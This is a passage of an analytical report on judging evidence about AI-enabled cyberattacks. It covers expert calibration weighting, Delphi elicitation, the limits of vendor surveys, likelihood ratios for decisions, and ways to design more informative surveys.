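| True answers in the four ranges | True answers between the 5% and 95% values | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
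| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ones. The product determines the weight of the expert's answers to the real questions. If the second and third experts in the table gave equally narrow ranges, the second would receive about 100 times the weight of the third. Critics object that the weights depend heavily on which calibration questions the analyst chooses, and that the score doesn't always reward experts for giving their honest beliefs.

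Calleo identifies another weakness in the standard score, which treats the calibration questions as independent even though one unusual event can affect many of the answers. Surveys that share a bias have a similar problem. For example, if one gang had an exceptional year, 20 questions about phishing losses in 20 American states could all have surprisingly high answers. A good expert would then seem badly calibrated after being wrong about a single thing. In Calleo's simulations, a test using the standard score should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts but rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

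The Delphi method improves estimates through discussion instead of weighting. Its core elements, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts estimate separately, see how the others answered and then revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But agreement after several rounds doesn't show that the group is right, because the experts may all have started with the same mistaken belief.

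Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi study for one of their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, on ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between them, and written reasons. They made a second round of estimates after an online workshop led by experienced forecasters.

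The questions tied expert opinion to something measurable, the hardest task an AI model can reliably complete. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, experts are given a task and asked to suppose that it marks a model's limit. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve, which an assessor can use to get a new estimate when a better model appears. The ransomware risk model required 50 estimates from each expert. A single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, which helps explain why so few people agreed to take part.

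Because the experts gave written reasons and repeated estimates, some of their errors were visible. One expert gave a value three times lower than the estimate for attackers without AI, and seems to have ignored that baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In an ordinary survey, both answers would have been counted and nobody would have noticed the errors. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

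The companion paper's method includes simple calibration exercises, but Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight in the final model rather than giving more weight to the more accurate ones, as Cooke's method does. Future studies could use Cooke's method with questions that might include how many complaints in the FBI's next report will mention AI, or what a finished but unpublished trial found. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial. Calibration questions could reveal this kind of error before anyone relies on the same people's risk estimates.

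Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the experts, which made it practical to fill in nine risk models instead of one. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often far lower, by up to 70%. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that nobody has yet checked the results against what happened. Structured elicitation is better than an ordinary survey at exposing disagreement and careless answers, but because the human estimates have not been checked either, it has not been shown to be more accurate about AI-enabled attacks.

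An assessor who uses both expert estimates and surveys should find out what the experts had read. If they based their estimates partly on vendor surveys, those surveys already influence the assessment through the estimates. Sources on AI risk can also share contributors. Malcolm Murray led the cyberattack models, co-wrote the paper by Jackson and colleagues, and was a chapter lead for the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

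### Whether surveys deserve more weight when better data lag

AI models improve faster than researchers can finish large studies. By July 2026, the latest breaches in Verizon's data were nine months old. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it nearly quadrupled over those nine months. RAND's hacking trial was out of date four weeks after publication. A survey can take a few weeks, and its respondents deal with current attacks.

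It is also becoming harder to compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers build it into their ordinary work, which may leave experiments with recruited participants as the only way to measure uplift. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless measures if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. On this view, it would be reckless to ignore thousands of worried professionals just because no trial has confirmed their fears.

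Urgency doesn't make a survey more informative. A majority that would appear with probability 0.95 if uplift were large and 0.85 if not has a likelihood ratio of 1.12, whether or not a trial exists. Urgency and high stakes should instead lower the probability at which a company or government acts. A precaution that costs £1 million and would prevent £4 million of losses if uplift were large is worth taking at any probability above 25%, so an assessor who starts at 30% should take it without waiting for a survey. If the precaution would prevent only £2 million of losses, the threshold is 50%, and a survey that raises the estimate from 30% to 32% doesn't change the decision. The survey changes it only if the losses prevented would be between about £3.1 million and £3.3 million.

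Surveys are often less current than this argument implies. Darktrace and CyberEdge finished interviewing in late 2025, before the release of the models that led Verizon's researchers to rewrite their section on software flaws. Testing a new model can be faster than running a survey, as RAND's follow-up with an AI agent showed.

As a trial ages, it becomes weaker evidence about current models (its likelihood ratio moves towards 1), so the survey makes up more of the little evidence that remains. A quick survey could also work as an alarm. If a monthly questionnaire with fixed wording showed a sudden rise in stolen accounts after a model's release, investigators would have good reason to look for a connection. A false alarm would waste some of their time, so they could act on much weaker evidence than a regulator would need to restrict the model. The questions would have to be about the thefts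 themselves rather than suspected AI use, because publicity about a new model could easily increase suspicion of AI without any change in attacks.

### Questions that would make a survey informative

Most of the weaknesses in these surveys are fixable. A survey designed to help with risk assessment would make the following changes:

- Ask for counts of account takeovers, fraudulent payments and blocked attempts before mentioning AI.
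- Ask about the most recent incident the team investigated, so that the result is a share of incidents rather than of organisations.
- Define an AI-enabled attack, and separate help with writing an email from an agent that carries out an intrusion.
- Ask what evidence respondents have for AI use. The options could run from the style of a message to a program that contacted an AI model, with "don't know" among them.
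- Offer balanced answers, including that attacks have become less harmful, and give a random half of the sample the opposite statement.
- Test respondents with emails of known origin and with an attack technique that the researchers have invented. If 15% claim to have seen the invented technique, a similar share of the reports about real ones may be mistaken.
- Include several calibration questions with known answers from different subjects, and publish the results separately for the respondents who did well.
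- Choose the main result before collecting any answers, then publish the whole questionnaire, the method of recruitment, the response rate and every result.
- Keep the wording and the sampling method the same from year to year.

Asking respondents for their evidence would probably improve surveys the most for the least effort. SANS could have made its 45% figure for "confirmed" attacks far more useful by asking how respondents had confirmed them. Random sampling would be more expensive, but the British government already does it, and could add a short question about evidence of AI use to its interviews with businesses that report an attack.

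Suppose such changes lowered the probability of a majority from 0.85 to 0.5 if there is no large uplift, and left it at 0.95 if there is. The likelihood ratio would rise to 1.9, and a majority would raise the assessor's estimate from 30% to 45%. To match the trial's ratio of 5, the changes would have to lower the 0.85 to 0.19.

Longer questionnaires put people off, and lawyers may forbid staff to describe incidents. Vendors also have little reason to pay for questions that will probably produce a smaller headline figure. Governments, insurers and universities are more likely to pay for them, and they could protect respondents by collecting the answers anonymously.

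Even with an excellent questionnaire, respondents can't know what would have happened without AI, but researchers could run an experiment alongside the survey. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails. With the companies' agreement, researchers could randomly choose which employees receive an AI-written email and which receive one that a person wrote in a realistic amount of time, then count the clicks in each group. They would learn how much AI changes the success rate of phishing at those companies, and could compare that with the estimates of the companies' own security managers.
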